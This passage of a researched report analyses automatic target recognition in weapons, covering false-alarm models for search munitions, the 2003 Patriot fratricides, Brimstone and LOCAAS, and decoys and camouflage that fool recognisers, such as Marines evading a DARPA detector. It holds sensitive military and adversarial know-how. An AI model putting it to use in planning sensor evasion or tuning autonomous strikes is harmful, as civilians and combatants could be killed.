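### A weapon that strikes the first target it declares

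An analyst can discard a false detection and look at the next one, but a weapon with a single warhead that acts on its own detections ends its mission the first time it attacks a false one. The weapon's chance of hitting the target therefore depends on how many false alarms it is likely to meet on the way.

Suppose the weapon sweeps an area once and one target stands at a random point in it. Let m be the number of false alarms the recogniser would raise, on average, over the whole area. If false alarms fall at random, the weapon gets through a fraction x of the area without one with probability e^(−mx). The target is equally likely to be at any x between 0 and 1, so averaging over x and multiplying by the detection rate P gives

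chance of striking the target = P(1 − e^(−m)) / m.

The weapon strikes nothing only if it misses the target and meets no false alarm. The probability of this is (1 − P)e^(−m). Subtracting this and the probability of striking the target from 1 gives the probability that the weapon strikes something that is not a target. Kish, Jacques and Pachter derived these formulas at the Air Force Institute of Technology in *Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions* (2005). The next table applies them to 10 square kilometres with the 2005 error rates, first with clutter alone and then with an average of five civilian vehicles, the same density as in the first example.

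| One target in 10 km² | m | Strikes the target | Strikes something else | Strikes nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive, clutter only | 10 | 9% | 91% | almost 0% |
| Sensitive, with civilian vehicles | 12.5 | 7% | 93% | almost 0% |
| Cautious, clutter only | 0.2 | 45% | 14% | 41% |
| Cautious, with civilian vehicles | 0.7 | 36% | 39% | 25% |

At the sensitive setting, a recogniser detects 90% of targets, but a weapon that relies on it hits the target less than one time in ten. The cautious setting is far better on both counts, but when civilian vehicles are present, the weapon is still slightly more likely to hit something else than to hit the target.

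If the target has left, or was never there because the intelligence was wrong, the chance of a false strike is 1 − e^(−m), where m is the expected number of false alarms. This is 18% at the cautious setting with clutter alone, and 50% with civilian vehicles present. At the sensitive setting, a false strike is almost certain.

The Air Force had reason to study this problem because it was developing a small flying munition, the Low Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS), to hunt for missile launchers, air defences and armour. Its *Supplemental Information Annex* for the powered version called for a search area of more than 50 square kilometres. The annex defined the false target attack rate as the number of false target reports divided by the area searched. The required rates are in a classified appendix.

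Jacques (2002), in *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis*, calculated that when searching 50 square kilometres, the chance of success starts to fall quickly once the false attack rate exceeds 0.01 per square kilometre. The cautious setting in the 2005 study produced false alarms from clutter alone at twice that rate, and the sensitive setting at a hundred times that rate. The comparison is rough because those recognisers used radar and LOCAAS used a laser sensor that records three-dimensional shape, but it shows how demanding the task was.

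In these models, false attacks matter more than missed targets. Gillen's *Cooperative Behavior Schemes for Improving the Effectiveness of Autonomous Wide Area Search* (2001) reproduces an analysis of how many munitions are needed for an 80% chance of destroying one fleeing launcher. The number was extremely sensitive to the false attack rate and fairly insensitive to the detection rate. Jacques also wrote that earlier analyses had found the false attack rate to be the most critical factor in success.

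Kish and colleagues considered a much better recogniser in an area with an average of 25 objects that could fool it. At the threshold that gave the best chance of hitting the target, the recogniser mistook only about 2.5% of those objects for targets. The weapon still had a 31.8% chance of a false attack and a 53.5% chance of hitting the target. When they set the threshold to cap the chance of a false attack at 20%, the chance of hitting the target fell only to 48.3%. A planner who cares only about destroying the target would choose the first threshold, but the second lowers the chance of a false attack by about twelve percentage points and the chance of a hit by only about five.

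They also let the threshold change during the flight. Without a cap, the best strategy was to become less selective as the search went on and to "go for broke" near the end, when there was little to lose by using the munition. That makes sense if a false attack only wastes a munition, but much less sense if the object might be a civilian truck.

The official definition of a false target for LOCAAS had the same limitation. It covered anything outside the mission's target set, whether a boulder, a civilian vehicle or a military vehicle that might be a target on another mission. Two munitions with the same false attack rate could therefore do very different amounts of harm.

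Adding weapons can increase the number of false strikes. Jacques noted that dividing an area among several munitions improves the chance of success, because each has less ground to cross. In a 50-square-kilometre area with one target and the same density of civilian vehicles as before, one weapon searching the whole area at the cautious setting has a 14% chance of striking the target and an 85% chance of a false strike. If five weapons each search a fifth of the area, four of them search ground with no target in it. The chance of striking the target rises to 36%, but the weapons also make an average of 2.4 false strikes.

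### Sending a second aircraft to check

One way to keep false alarms from becoming strikes is to have another aircraft inspect each detection. Dougherty's panel worked out how fast that aircraft would have to fly. If the first aircraft searches A square kilometres an hour and raises φ false alarms per square kilometre, a new false alarm appears every 1/(Aφ) hours. Neighbouring false alarms are roughly 1/√φ kilometres apart. Dividing the distance by the time gives the speed needed to keep up:

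speed = A√φ.

For a sensor that covers 4,000 square kilometres an hour, the sensitive setting would require a speed of 4,000 kilometres an hour, more than three times the speed of sound. The cautious setting would require about 570 kilometres an hour. The required speed varies with the square root of the number of false alarms, so cutting false alarms fiftyfold reduces it only about sevenfold. Including the civilian vehicles from the first example raises the speed for the cautious setting to about 1,060 kilometres an hour.

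A slower aircraft, flying at 300 kilometres an hour, could check the detections from only 300 of the 4,000 square kilometres searched each hour at the sensitive setting, or about 2,100 at the cautious one, counting clutter alone. Keeping up with the search would take 14 such aircraft at the sensitive setting and two at the cautious one. One aircraft could also do both jobs, pausing its search to check each detection. If each check took a minute, it would cover about 60 square kilometres an hour at the sensitive setting and 1,700 at the cautious one.

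The panel assumed that the confirming aircraft must fly directly over each object. A sensor with a range of 2 kilometres in every direction would reduce the speed needed at the cautious setting from about 570 to 250 kilometres an hour. The panel also assumed that confirmation is always correct, so its calculation shows what it would take to check every detection but not how many errors would remain.

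### When the problem shrinks

In the 300-metre search box from the terminal guidance example, if clutter were the only source of false targets, a weapon at the sensitive setting would strike the target 86% of the time and something else 5% of the time. With an average of one civilian vehicle also in the box, it would strike the target 68% of the time and something else 26% of the time. The small box helps mainly by leaving out other objects, so it offers less protection on a busy road.

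The search area has to be large enough to contain the target. A launcher that drives away at 30 kilometres an hour could be anywhere in an area of 79 square kilometres after ten minutes, and 314 after twenty. False alarms increase in proportion to the area, so doubling the delay quadruples them.

Good intelligence about a target's position helps only if the weapon stops searching when it gets too far from that position. Kish and colleagues modelled a munition that spirals outward from an estimated position to a distance of ten times the typical error in that estimate. With one fixed recognition threshold and a 20% cap on false attacks, its chance of striking the target was about 6%, because the threshold had to be strict enough to limit false attacks over all the empty ground further out. Results improved substantially when the munition could switch off its recogniser partway through the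 search.

Requiring a second munition to confirm a target can also help when false attacks are common. Jacques simulated pairs of munitions that attacked only when both declared the same object a target. At 0.05 false attacks per square kilometre, with a fairly lethal warhead, this raised the chance of success from 20% to 49%. At 0.005, it lowered the chance from 72% to 70%, because the second munition sometimes rejected a real target. Dunkel's simulations showed the same pattern, and munitions that needed confirmation destroyed fewer targets when false attacks were already rare.

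Those results assumed that the two munitions make independent mistakes, but a truck that one munition mistakes for a target is more likely than average to be mistaken for one by the next. In one of Jacques's examples, a recogniser mistakes 10% of non-targets for targets on average, with rates of 5%, 10% and 20% for different types. After one false report, the chance that a second munition makes the same mistake rises from 10% to 14.5%. The recognisers in the 2005 study would probably do worse, since at the sensitive setting they classified 90% of target-sized non-target vehicles as targets. Even if two looks at such a vehicle were independent, both would be wrong 81% of the time.

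A different kind of sensor should do more to reduce false alarms, because the things on the ground that cause them vary from one sensor to another. Dougherty's panel favoured a simple arrangement in which a coarse sensor searches a wide area and passes locations to a sharper one that identifies the objects. Engineers can predict how such a pair will perform from separate tests of each sensor. Combining evidence from several sensors into a single judgement might reduce errors further, but in 2005 the panel had no figures for how much.

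## What happened when fielded weapons classified targets themselves?

Weapons that classified objects on their own worked best when planners could control the conditions the software would operate in. Cruise missiles of the 1980s successfully matched the ground below them to stored maps. In 2003 the Patriot air defence system shot down two allied aircraft amid heavy friendly air traffic, which its automatic mode was not designed to handle. The public evidence is uneven because inquiries examined the failures closely, while most of the successes have no published error rates.

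### Recognising the ground, then vehicles

Terrain contour matching (TERCOM), developed in the mid-1960s, lets a cruise missile work out its position from the shape of the land. A radar altimeter measures the missile's height above the ground, and subtracting that from the missile's altitude gives the height of the ground. After n measurements, the computer compares the ground heights, h₁ to hₙ, with the heights on a stored map, m₁ to mₙ, along the path for each possible position. The position with the smallest average difference |hᵢ − mᵢ| is the best estimate.

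TERCOM, which compared ground heights, entered service on the Air Launched Cruise Missile in the 1980s. The Tomahawk's Digital Scene Matching Area Correlator (DSMAC) compared pictures of the ground instead. People had already chosen the target, and according to Dougherty, both systems only corrected the missile's inertial navigation, which estimates position from measured acceleration and drifts over time.

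Matching the ground to a stored map is an unusually easy recognition problem. Planners know the route in advance, so they can choose stretches of ground with a distinctive shape and map only those. The terrain doesn't move, and the software never has to decide whether anything is hostile. Snow or bomb damage can change a scene, and flat ground gives TERCOM little to match, but planners can foresee much of this.

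The Apache Longbow helicopter's radar has a harder task because its targets are vehicles. It sorts them into broad types, such as tracked or wheeled, and the crew decides whether to fire. Sorting vehicles this broadly is still easier than telling a dozen types apart, as the recognisers in the Air Force's 2005 study had to do.

Dougherty's panel saw narrow tasks, limited aims and repeated revision in these systems, and all three reduce the damage from distribution shift. A narrow task limits the conditions a recogniser can face, limited aims make its mistakes less harmful, and revision lets engineers deal with conditions that the first version handled badly. But the panel counted these systems as successes because they reached service, and its history of them gives no error rates. It also judged that fielded systems lacked a robust way to detect, identify and track both stationary and moving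 targets.

The panel was more optimistic about aircraft, and thought ATR could give pilots high-confidence identification of airborne targets. The sky has no tree lines or parked lorries, but Patriot's record shows that confusers are still a problem there.

### A Tornado in the wrong class

Patriot is the US Army's main air and missile defence system. Its radar tracks objects in the sky, and its software sorts them into classes such as aircraft, ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar transmissions. Operators see these classifications as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review.

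The software recognised hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply to an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal. A ground station or aircraft sends this coded radio signal, and a friendly aircraft's equipment answers automatically. *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Ministry of Defence's published summary of the British inquiry, explains that the criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they reflected the many types available worldwide.

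Late on 22 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait. As it began to descend from about 18,000 feet, its flight profile met the criteria for an anti-radiation missile. A nearby Patriot crew, watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles, saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal and got no response. They fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed, and killed both airmen.

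The inquiry, an RAF Board, found that several other things had gone wrong as well.

| Failure | What the Board found | What it thought would otherwise have happened |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Criteria covered missiles worldwide instead of the known Iraqi threat | The summary does not say whether narrower criteria would have excluded this flight |
| Aircraft's IFF | A fault unknown to the aircrew, most likely a power failure | A reply in the encrypted mode would have prevented the engagement |
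| Battery's IFF | The codes for an unencrypted mode used by all coalition aircraft were not loaded | The accident would have been less likely |
| Communications | The battery's equipment was still on its way from the US | The crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft |
| Doctrine and training | Crews learned to engage early and trust the system, with little practice at spotting false alarms | After a delay, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft |
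| Airspace planning | Return procedures took no account of where Patriot batteries were | The Tornado might have taken another route |

Only the first row describes a fault in the recogniser, and a correct IFF reply would have hidden it, so official accounts could emphasise different causes. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (DVIDS, 2004) reports that US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failed IFF equipment and found no negligence. The British Board also blamed the classification criteria. Its account is more convincing because transponders fail, and a classifier that treats a missing reply as a sign of hostility has to allow for that.

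The accounts also disagree about how long the crew had to decide. The Ministry of Defence says about a minute. Hawley (2007) says less than ten seconds in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, an Army Research Laboratory review. The difference matters because waiting was one of the few ways the crew could have discovered the error.

### A missile that may not have existed

After the first loss, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. They left Patriot units in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until someone returned the launchers to ready.

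On 2 April, the system reported a ballistic missile near Karbala in central Iraq. According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), the track was false, and investigators later traced it to electromagnetic interference between radars. The officer directing the battle from battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor switched on its seeker near the predicted target, found no missile there, and homed on a nearby US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot.

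A press report in the AI Incident Database gives Central Command's version, in which the battery mistook the aircraft itself for a missile and headquarters labelled its flight path a missile track. In this version the software misclassified a real object, whereas in the other account it detected an object that wasn't there. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, warned that there was often too little data to establish exactly what caused the friendly-fire incidents. Its full report is classified.

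The second loss is therefore weaker evidence about classification than the first, but stronger evidence about the automatic mode, because a misunderstood order was enough to cause a launch against a false track.

### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board still judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Iraq fired nine ballistic missiles at areas Patriot was defending, and the system engaged all nine, with eight successes and one probable success. US units made eleven engagements in all, so by Hawley's count 18% of them hit allied aircraft. In the previous section's terms, precision was 9 out of 11, or 82%.

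Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for each missile. The two losses were about one in 20,000 sorties, a rate that would look excellent in almost any test of a recogniser. The Board pointed out that the 60 deployed Patriot units could potentially have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even very rare failures could kill. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and Patriot had engaged them all, the same two mistakes would have been 0.2% of engagements.

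The same ratio makes a missing IFF reply weaker evidence that a target is hostile. Suppose there are 4,000 friendly flights and one enemy missile. If IFF fails on one flight in a thousand, four friendly aircraft will fail to reply, as will the missile. If it fails on one flight in twenty, 200 friendly aircraft will fail to reply. These failure rates are illustrative, but the Board found that the encrypted IFF mode "performed very poorly" in the war, as it had in many training exercises. The Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed the problem.

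Patriot's operating method suited a different war from the one it was used in. The Board said that the protocol was largely automatic, that operators were trained to trust the software, and that heavy missile attacks would require such a design. Hawley, citing a contractor's engineer, traces the automatic mode's engagement logic to Safeguard, an American anti-missile system of the 1970s built to fight the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. A nuclear warhead that gets through would do enormous damage, and few friendly aircraft fly that high, but Patriot works lower down, among ordinary air traffic.

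The Army seems to have understood the difference at first. When Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army told units not to use the automatic mode. Upgrades from 1988 onwards gave the system a limited defence against ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for people to control each step. Crews used the automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds in 1991, and Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft in that war. Training then concentrated on ballistic missiles, and the Army admitted in a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) that some of the skills operators needed to follow all air traffic had "atrophied".

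After the F/A-18 loss, the Air Force withdrew Patriot's authority to fire, even in self-defence, and the system launched no more missiles in that war. The Army later added oversight of firing decisions, changed the software and included similar incidents in training. In a 2006 operational test of the new software, friendly-fire incidents and the conditions behind them were still "all-too-frequent". Hawley wrote in 2017 that such incidents still occurred in tests, particularly when events didn't follow the script and operators faced situations they hadn't trained for. He gives no rates, so readers can't tell how much the changes helped.

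New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* discusses three F-15s lost over Kuwait in 2026, but leaves open whether a Patriot battery or a Kuwaiti fighter shot them down, so the case adds little evidence for now.

### Brimstone after the Cold War

Brimstone is a British air-launched missile that can find armoured vehicles without help from the aircraft. Its radar scans a strip of ground ahead and classifies what it detects. The crew enters information including the target position, where the search should start and stop, and where the missile should destroy itself if it finds nothing (Mulholland, 2006, *The Royal Air Force's New Precision Strike Weapon*). Several missiles can search the same area, or each can take a different vehicle in a column.

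These settings limit the area in which the recogniser can make a mistake, as the small search box does in terminal guidance, but they don't help it tell vehicles apart within that area. In service trials in 2005, the RAF fired 22 missiles at stationary and moving targets, using every attack mode, and 21 hit. Mulholland's briefing does not mention civilian vehicles or other objects that could be mistaken for targets, so the trials show that the missile could find and hit a target but not how often it would choose the wrong one.

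The RAF ordered Brimstone for use against massed Soviet-style armour, but by the time it entered service in 2005, British forces were fighting insurgents in Iraq and would soon be doing so across southern Afghanistan. FlightGlobal (2008) reported that the missile's fire-and-forget mode had "posed a challenge to military planners", and that the RAF was paying for a new seeker that would put a person in the loop and reduce the risk of hitting the wrong target. Defense Media Network's *Dual-Mode Brimstone Missile Proves Itself in Combat* says the original weapon was unusable under the rules of engagement, which required somebody to watch the target until impact. It adds that a school bus and a pickup truck full of insurgents look much the same on the missile's radar. This is a secondary account that does not quote the rules, but it fits the official decision to add laser guidance.

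Britain thus dealt with the shift by restricting the recogniser's role as a precaution, rather than after a mistaken strike on a civilian vehicle. The autonomous mode was later used in Libya in September 2011, when NATO found a large concentration of armoured vehicles, a situation much closer to the one the designers had in mind. RAF Tornados fired about two dozen missiles in the first combat salvo guided by radar, according to the UK government's *RAF conducts precision strikes over Libya*. Observers saw seven or eight vehicles on fire, and the government thought others had probably been destroyed or badly damaged.

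That leaves two-thirds of the missiles without a confirmed result in the public account. Defense Media Network's reported success rate of 98% for more than 120 Brimstones in Libya doesn't settle how they performed, because earlier shots there had used laser guidance. MBDA's *Brimstone datasheet* (2025) still lists fire-and-forget attacks on several targets at once, alongside laser guidance for static targets and combined laser and radar guidance for fast-moving targets in clutter.

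### LOCAAS

The Low Cost Autonomous Attack System, the search munition behind many of the calculations in the previous section, never reached service, though its early flights went well. In the last of three tests of an unpowered version, an aircraft released the munition 1.8 kilometres from an array of tanks and a Scud launcher, and the munition picked out the launcher. Warwick, who reported the test for FlightGlobal, cites the manufacturer's claim that it would have scored a direct hit if it had carried a warhead. The flight was short and headed towards a known array, so it tested whether the munition could choose between military vehicles more than whether it could find them.

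The powered version of LOCAAS would fly for up to 30 minutes and search 33 square nautical miles (about 113 square kilometres), according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). An industry briefing reproduced in FAS's *LOCAAS Evolution Continued* stated that the weapon needed advanced recognition software to limit false alarms in wide-area search.

By the earlier formulas, a munition that searched all 113 square kilometres with no target present would have a 68% chance of attacking something if its software made 0.01 false attacks per square kilometre. Jacques found that success falls quickly above that rate. To reduce the chance of a false attack to 10%, the software could make only about one false attack per 1,000 square kilometres.

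In 1998 the Air Force awarded Lockheed Martin an almost $33 million contract to demonstrate the powered version. FlightGlobal had reported a target price of $30,000 each and possible production by 2004. Instead, in 2005 the company was testing a version with an operator in the loop. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that it flew more than 40 nautical miles in 15 minutes and searched for, identified and reported targets. Lockheed counted five successful flights by then, one with a live warhead. The original design was meant to hunt independently until it found a target or ran out of fuel, according to *Scaling up wide-area-search-munition teams* (2009).

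Military Periscope's *Low Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS)* records the programme's cancellation, but the official reason is unclear. False alarms are a plausible factor, because the engineers knew about the problem, the later test added an operator, and Dougherty's panel concluded in the same year that ATR was not ready for autonomous weapons. But cost or changed priorities could also have ended the programme, and the panel thought that ATR combined with three-dimensional laser sensors was showing promise. LOCAAS is therefore good evidence that wide-area search is demanding, but it does not prove that the recogniser failed.

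### Targets that transmit

Anti-radar loitering munitions avoid much of this difficulty because most of the clutter that causes errors in image recognition, such as trees and tractors, doesn't emit radar signals. A weapon such as the Israeli Harpy circles over an area, detects radar transmissions and dives at the source. It can compare a signal's frequency, pulse length and pulse spacing with those of known air defence radars.

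*Hands on the Trigger* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) lists Harpy-class munitions among weapons that have been in service for decades and can select and engage targets without human intervention under defined conditions. Their long service shows that armed forces accept this kind of autonomy, but no public record comparable to the Patriot inquiries shows how often these weapons have attacked the wrong transmitter.

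A radar signal also indicates the type of equipment but not who owns it. Two armies may operate the same radar, and a civilian radar may transmit in a similar band. In 2003 a US pilot fired on a Patriot battery, believing it was an enemy missile system. The Defense Science Board doesn't explain how the pilot reached that belief, so the incident can't be attributed to signal matching, but it shows that an active air defence radar can be mistaken for an enemy's. If a radar crew switches off its radar, the weapon has no signal to recognise. An enemy can also set up false transmitters as decoys.

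### Do hand-written rules count as evidence about shift?

Patriot's failures are relevant to learned recognisers, even though engineers wrote its classification criteria by hand and there was no training set for the war to differ from. A handwritten rule also depends on what its author expects it to encounter, and decision theory makes this dependence exact.

Suppose a system observes a track x and must choose between treating it as a missile and treating it as an aircraft. To keep the expected cost of mistakes as low as possible, it should engage only when

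P(x given missile) / P(x given aircraft) > (number of aircraft / number of missiles) × (harm from shooting an aircraft / harm from sparing a missile).

The left side measures how strongly the track points to a missile. If the two mistakes are equally bad and there are as many missiles as aircraft, any evidence favouring a missile is enough to classify the track as one. With 4,000 aircraft for each missile, a missile has to be more than 4,000 times as likely as an aircraft to produce that track. Whether or not Patriot's designers used this formula, any fixed criteria work well for some mixes of traffic and badly for others, just as a threshold learned from data does. A low threshold made sense for Safeguard because few aircraft were around and missing a warhead would have been terrible, whereas Iraq in 2003 had many aircraft and few missiles.

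The Tornado case is therefore relevant to distribution shift, particularly the kind in which proportions change. Brimstone is an example of unfamiliar surroundings and new confusers, though the RAF acted before the software could fail in combat.

The comparison has limits, because the British Board could identify a faulty criterion and recommend a narrower one, whereas a neural network has no single rule to read and correct. The missing codes and radios in 2003 were local to one battery, but the Board described the missile criteria as generic, so other batteries with the same software presumably shared the weakness. Small Wars Journal is therefore only half right to contrast a 2003 failure in one battery's identification system with a modern failure repeated wherever the same AI model runs.

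Distribution shift does not explain equipment faults, such as a transponder's power failure, or human errors, such as a misunderstood order. Hawley also found that operational tests before the war had already shown the Army that Patriot tended to misclassify tracks. Software upgrades had not fully corrected the problem when the Army went to war, and operator training did not cover it.

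## How do decoys and camouflage change the problem?

Decoys and camouflage are harder to prepare for than bad weather, because an enemy picks them to defeat the recogniser and changes them when they stop working. Marines defeated a learned recogniser this way in an American trial. The best-known wartime cases are weaker evidence than they seem, because the decoys in Kosovo fooled people rather than automatic recognisers, and there is no public proof that the tyres laid on Russian bombers ever made a weapon miss.

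### When the enemy chooses the conditions

Suppose testers try a recogniser in ten equally common conditions, each a different mix of light, ground and vehicle covering. It detects 95% of trucks in nine of the conditions and 15% in the tenth, for an average of 87%. If the conditions remain equally common, 87% is a fair forecast. But an enemy who discovers the tenth condition can put every truck into it, reducing the same recogniser's detection rate to 15%.

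A recogniser's average detection rate is Σ wᵢpᵢ, where pᵢ is the detection rate in condition i and wᵢ is how often that condition occurs. Testers estimate both from past data, but in war the enemy influences the weights wᵢ. An enemy who knew every pᵢ and could create any condition at will would reduce the detection rate to the lowest pᵢ. Real enemies know less, and they can't create every condition because their trucks still have to carry supplies. The detection rate in use will fall somewhere between the estimated average and the lowest pᵢ, and more past data can't show where.

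For the same reason, how often a disguise appeared in the past is a poor guide to how often it will appear in future. Aerial photographs from before 2023 can have included very few bombers with tyres on their wings, so a test set with realistic proportions would have given that condition almost no weight. An enemy will also abandon a paint scheme once engineers have trained a recogniser to cope with it, whereas training for snow doesn't make snow rarer.

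An enemy can look for weak points by trial and error or by studying captured equipment. Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, reports that Ukrainian investigators found unencrypted, readable object-recognition software in the drone's wreckage. Anyone who recovers such software can examine which objects it is designed to recognize without waiting for another attack.

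### False targets, hidden targets and saturation

A decoy draws fire that might have hit a real target, while camouflage stops a recogniser from flagging one. Large numbers of decoys also saturate the system with false detections, which lowers precision and takes up the time of whoever checks them. The earlier example of 10 targets and 50 civilian vehicles in 100 square kilometres shows how these effects combine. The table uses the cautious setting from the Air Force's 2005 study and assumes that the recogniser flags decoys at the same rate as uncamouflaged targets.

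| Situation | Real targets flagged | Other objects flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deception | 5 | 7 | 42% |
| 20 convincing decoys | 5 | 17 | 23% |
| Camouflage that halves the detection rate | 2.5 | 7 | 26% |
| Both | 2.5 | 17 | 13% |

The decoys nearly halve precision without changing the detection rate, so a test that reported only detections would not show the drop. A stricter threshold removes ordinary clutter, which tends to score lower than targets, but it wouldn't help much with convincing decoys, which score as high as real targets.

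When vehicles are camouflaged, operators may instead be tempted to lower the detection threshold until the system finds the hidden vehicles again. In the 2005 study, moving from the cautious to the sensitive setting raised the share of non-targets flagged from 10% to 50%. An army that camouflages its trucks can therefore put civilian trucks in more danger, even though the civilian trucks look the same as before. According to Dougherty, deception in general raises the false alarm rate at any given detection rate.

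### Kosovo, where people were looking

After NATO's 1999 air campaign in Kosovo, General Henry Shelton, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, claimed that it had destroyed around 120 tanks, about 220 armoured personnel carriers and up to 450 artillery and mortar pieces. Democracy Now!'s *Serbian Historian Responds to Pentagon Report On NATO Bombing* contrasts these figures with a later *Newsweek* report of only 14 tanks. The commander of the Serbian forces had admitted to losing 13. NATO's own September 1999 review counted 93 tanks hit, with 26 total losses and 67 severely damaged.

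*Newsweek* took its number from what it called a suppressed Air Force report. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks* says the document was a working draft from August 1999, and quotes Brigadier General John Corley, the US Air Force's chief analyst in Europe, denying that anyone had suppressed a study. The same magazine's *True Blue* defends the higher count and explains that the assessment team looked at equipment still in Kosovo. The team could not have inspected any tank there that the Serbs had already towed away.

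The counts are closer than the argument suggests. Fourteen wrecks is not far from 26 total losses if the Serbs removed some of the wrecks, and most of the remaining gap is the 67 tanks that NATO classed as damaged. But many tanks certainly survived. Fisk (1999), in *Liberation Of Kosovo*, reports that NATO officers logged 250 undamaged tanks leaving in the first stage of the Serbian withdrawal alone.

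It is less clear how much of this overcount was due to decoys. The Independent reported that fake tanks took many more hits than real ones, and that aircraft "destroyed" a fake bridge many times while the real one stood 300 metres away. NATO's review found only nine dummies among the tanks NATO had thought destroyed. It counted 93 of 181 targeted tanks as hit, so the nine dummies would explain only about a tenth of the remaining 88. Both accounts could be true if pilots struck the same dummies repeatedly.

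In Kosovo, pilots and analysts watching from high altitude made these mistakes. This is good evidence that distance and deception can mislead people, but little evidence of how a learned recogniser would have done on the same images.

### Tyres on Russian bombers

In late summer 2023, satellite images showed Tu-95 and Tu-160 bombers covered with tyres at Engels, a Russian air base that Ukrainian drones had attacked repeatedly. By October 2024 the practice had spread to Olenya, inside the Arctic Circle, where Tu-95s had up to 20 tyres on each wing, according to DroneXL (2024).

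The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* argues that the tyres were meant to confuse missiles whose nose sensors, called seekers, compare the scene ahead with stored pictures. Ukraine had begun using missiles with infrared imaging seekers at around that time. Some observers thought the tyres were there to protect the aircraft physically. But Russia also painted silhouettes of bombers on the tarmac at Engels, which would offer no physical protection. This supports the idea that Russia was trying to mislead people or sensors looking from above.

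According to the article's headline, the US military confirmed this explanation, but the supposed confirmation was a narrower remark. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, made it at a public discussion in September 2024. In the transcript, CSIS's *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight*, Moore says that many computer-vision models have difficulty recognising a plane from above once there are tyres on its wings, and calls this a "classic unclassified example". The remark does not mention Russia or any weapon that missed.

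Moore's remark is credible evidence that tyres can confuse machine-learning recognition models, since her command was using such models. It doesn't establish that tyres confused the seekers on Ukrainian missiles, which may match images by simpler methods. Russia's continued use of tyres doesn't establish this either, because they are cheap enough to keep using on the chance that they help.

### The Marines and the cardboard box

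The clearest case of people defeating a learned recogniser comes from Squad X, a DARPA programme that aimed to help infantry squads work with AI and autonomous systems in close combat (DARPA, 2019). The programme included a system to detect people approaching a squad.

To provide training data, Marines spent six days walking around in front of an AI detection system carried by a robot. On the seventh day, the engineers challenged them to reach the robot and touch it without being detected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one carried branches to look like a fir tree. The system detected none of the eight Marines who took part. Paul Scharre describes the test in *Four Battlegrounds*, based on an account by Phil Root of DARPA, and Task & Purpose retells it in *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*.

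Scharre attributes this to training data that covered people walking but not somersaulting or hiding in a box. A human guard would easily have seen through these tricks. The Marines knew what the training data contained because they had provided it, and they needed only a day to find behavior it didn't cover.

Eight successful approaches are a small sample. A system that detected 30% of such approaches would miss eight in a row about once in 17 trials, and more often if Marines who moved together tended to escape notice together. A DARPA spokesperson told Business Insider (*Marines fooled a DARPA robot by hiding in a cardboard box*, 2023) that this was an early prototype, and that the next experiment exceeded expectations in a far more challenging environment. DARPA gave no figures, and it is unclear whether anyone tried to fool the system that time. Scharre also said the result did not indicate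 what AI could do in 2023. The trial shows how a recogniser trained on a narrow set of examples can fail, but not how often a current one would.

### Decoy drones over Ukraine

Russia has sent unarmed decoy drones alongside armed ones since 2024. On radar they look enough like armed Shahed drones for Ukrainian air defences to treat them as threats. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, cites media reports that decoys made up half of the swarms, and puts the price of a decoy below $10,000. Western surface-to-air interceptors cost from several hundred thousand to several million dollars. Ukraine has built its own long-range decoy, the Spectr, to exhaust Russian air defences in the same way.

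These decoys exploit what radar can measure, and they can work even if nobody is fooled about how many there are. Suppose a share p of incoming drones is armed, an armed drone would do damage D, and an interceptor that always hits costs c. If the defender can't tell the drones apart, it pays to fire at each one when

p × D > c.

If half the drones are armed and an interceptor costs $1 million, firing makes sense whenever an armed drone would do more than $2 million of damage. The defender expects to waste half its interceptors on unarmed drones, so stopping each armed one takes two on average.

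A cheaper interceptor changes this calculation more than a somewhat better recogniser would. Maurin gives a price of $2,500 for Ukraine's Sting interceptor drone. At that price, a Sting is worth firing at any drone with an even chance of causing more than $5,000 of damage, and a $10,000 decoy costs as much as four Stings. The advantage then shifts to the defender, unless bringing down one decoy usually takes more than four Stings.

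This reasoning depends on false targets being empty drones. It doesn't apply to a weapon that attacks vehicles, because a false target may be a lorry with civilians in it, and hitting it is just as serious if the munition is cheap.

On the ground, much of the deception is still aimed at people. Maurin, who served in a Ukrainian command post near Pokrovsk, describes a fake radio call in January 2025 that drew Russian soldiers out of a bunker and revealed who held the trench. In December 2026, Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance* reported that Russian forces had placed an obvious dummy launcher near better-hidden real equipment to mislead drone operators. Miller (2026), in *Russia ‘uses dummy soldiers’ to fool Ukrainian drones*, describes mannequins in trenches as a possible trap for AI recognition. That intention is plausible,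 but it isn't evidence that a recogniser attacked a mannequin. Maurin, whose company develops decoys, says their effect on automated classifiers has been proposed but not observed.

### Striped trucks and second sensors

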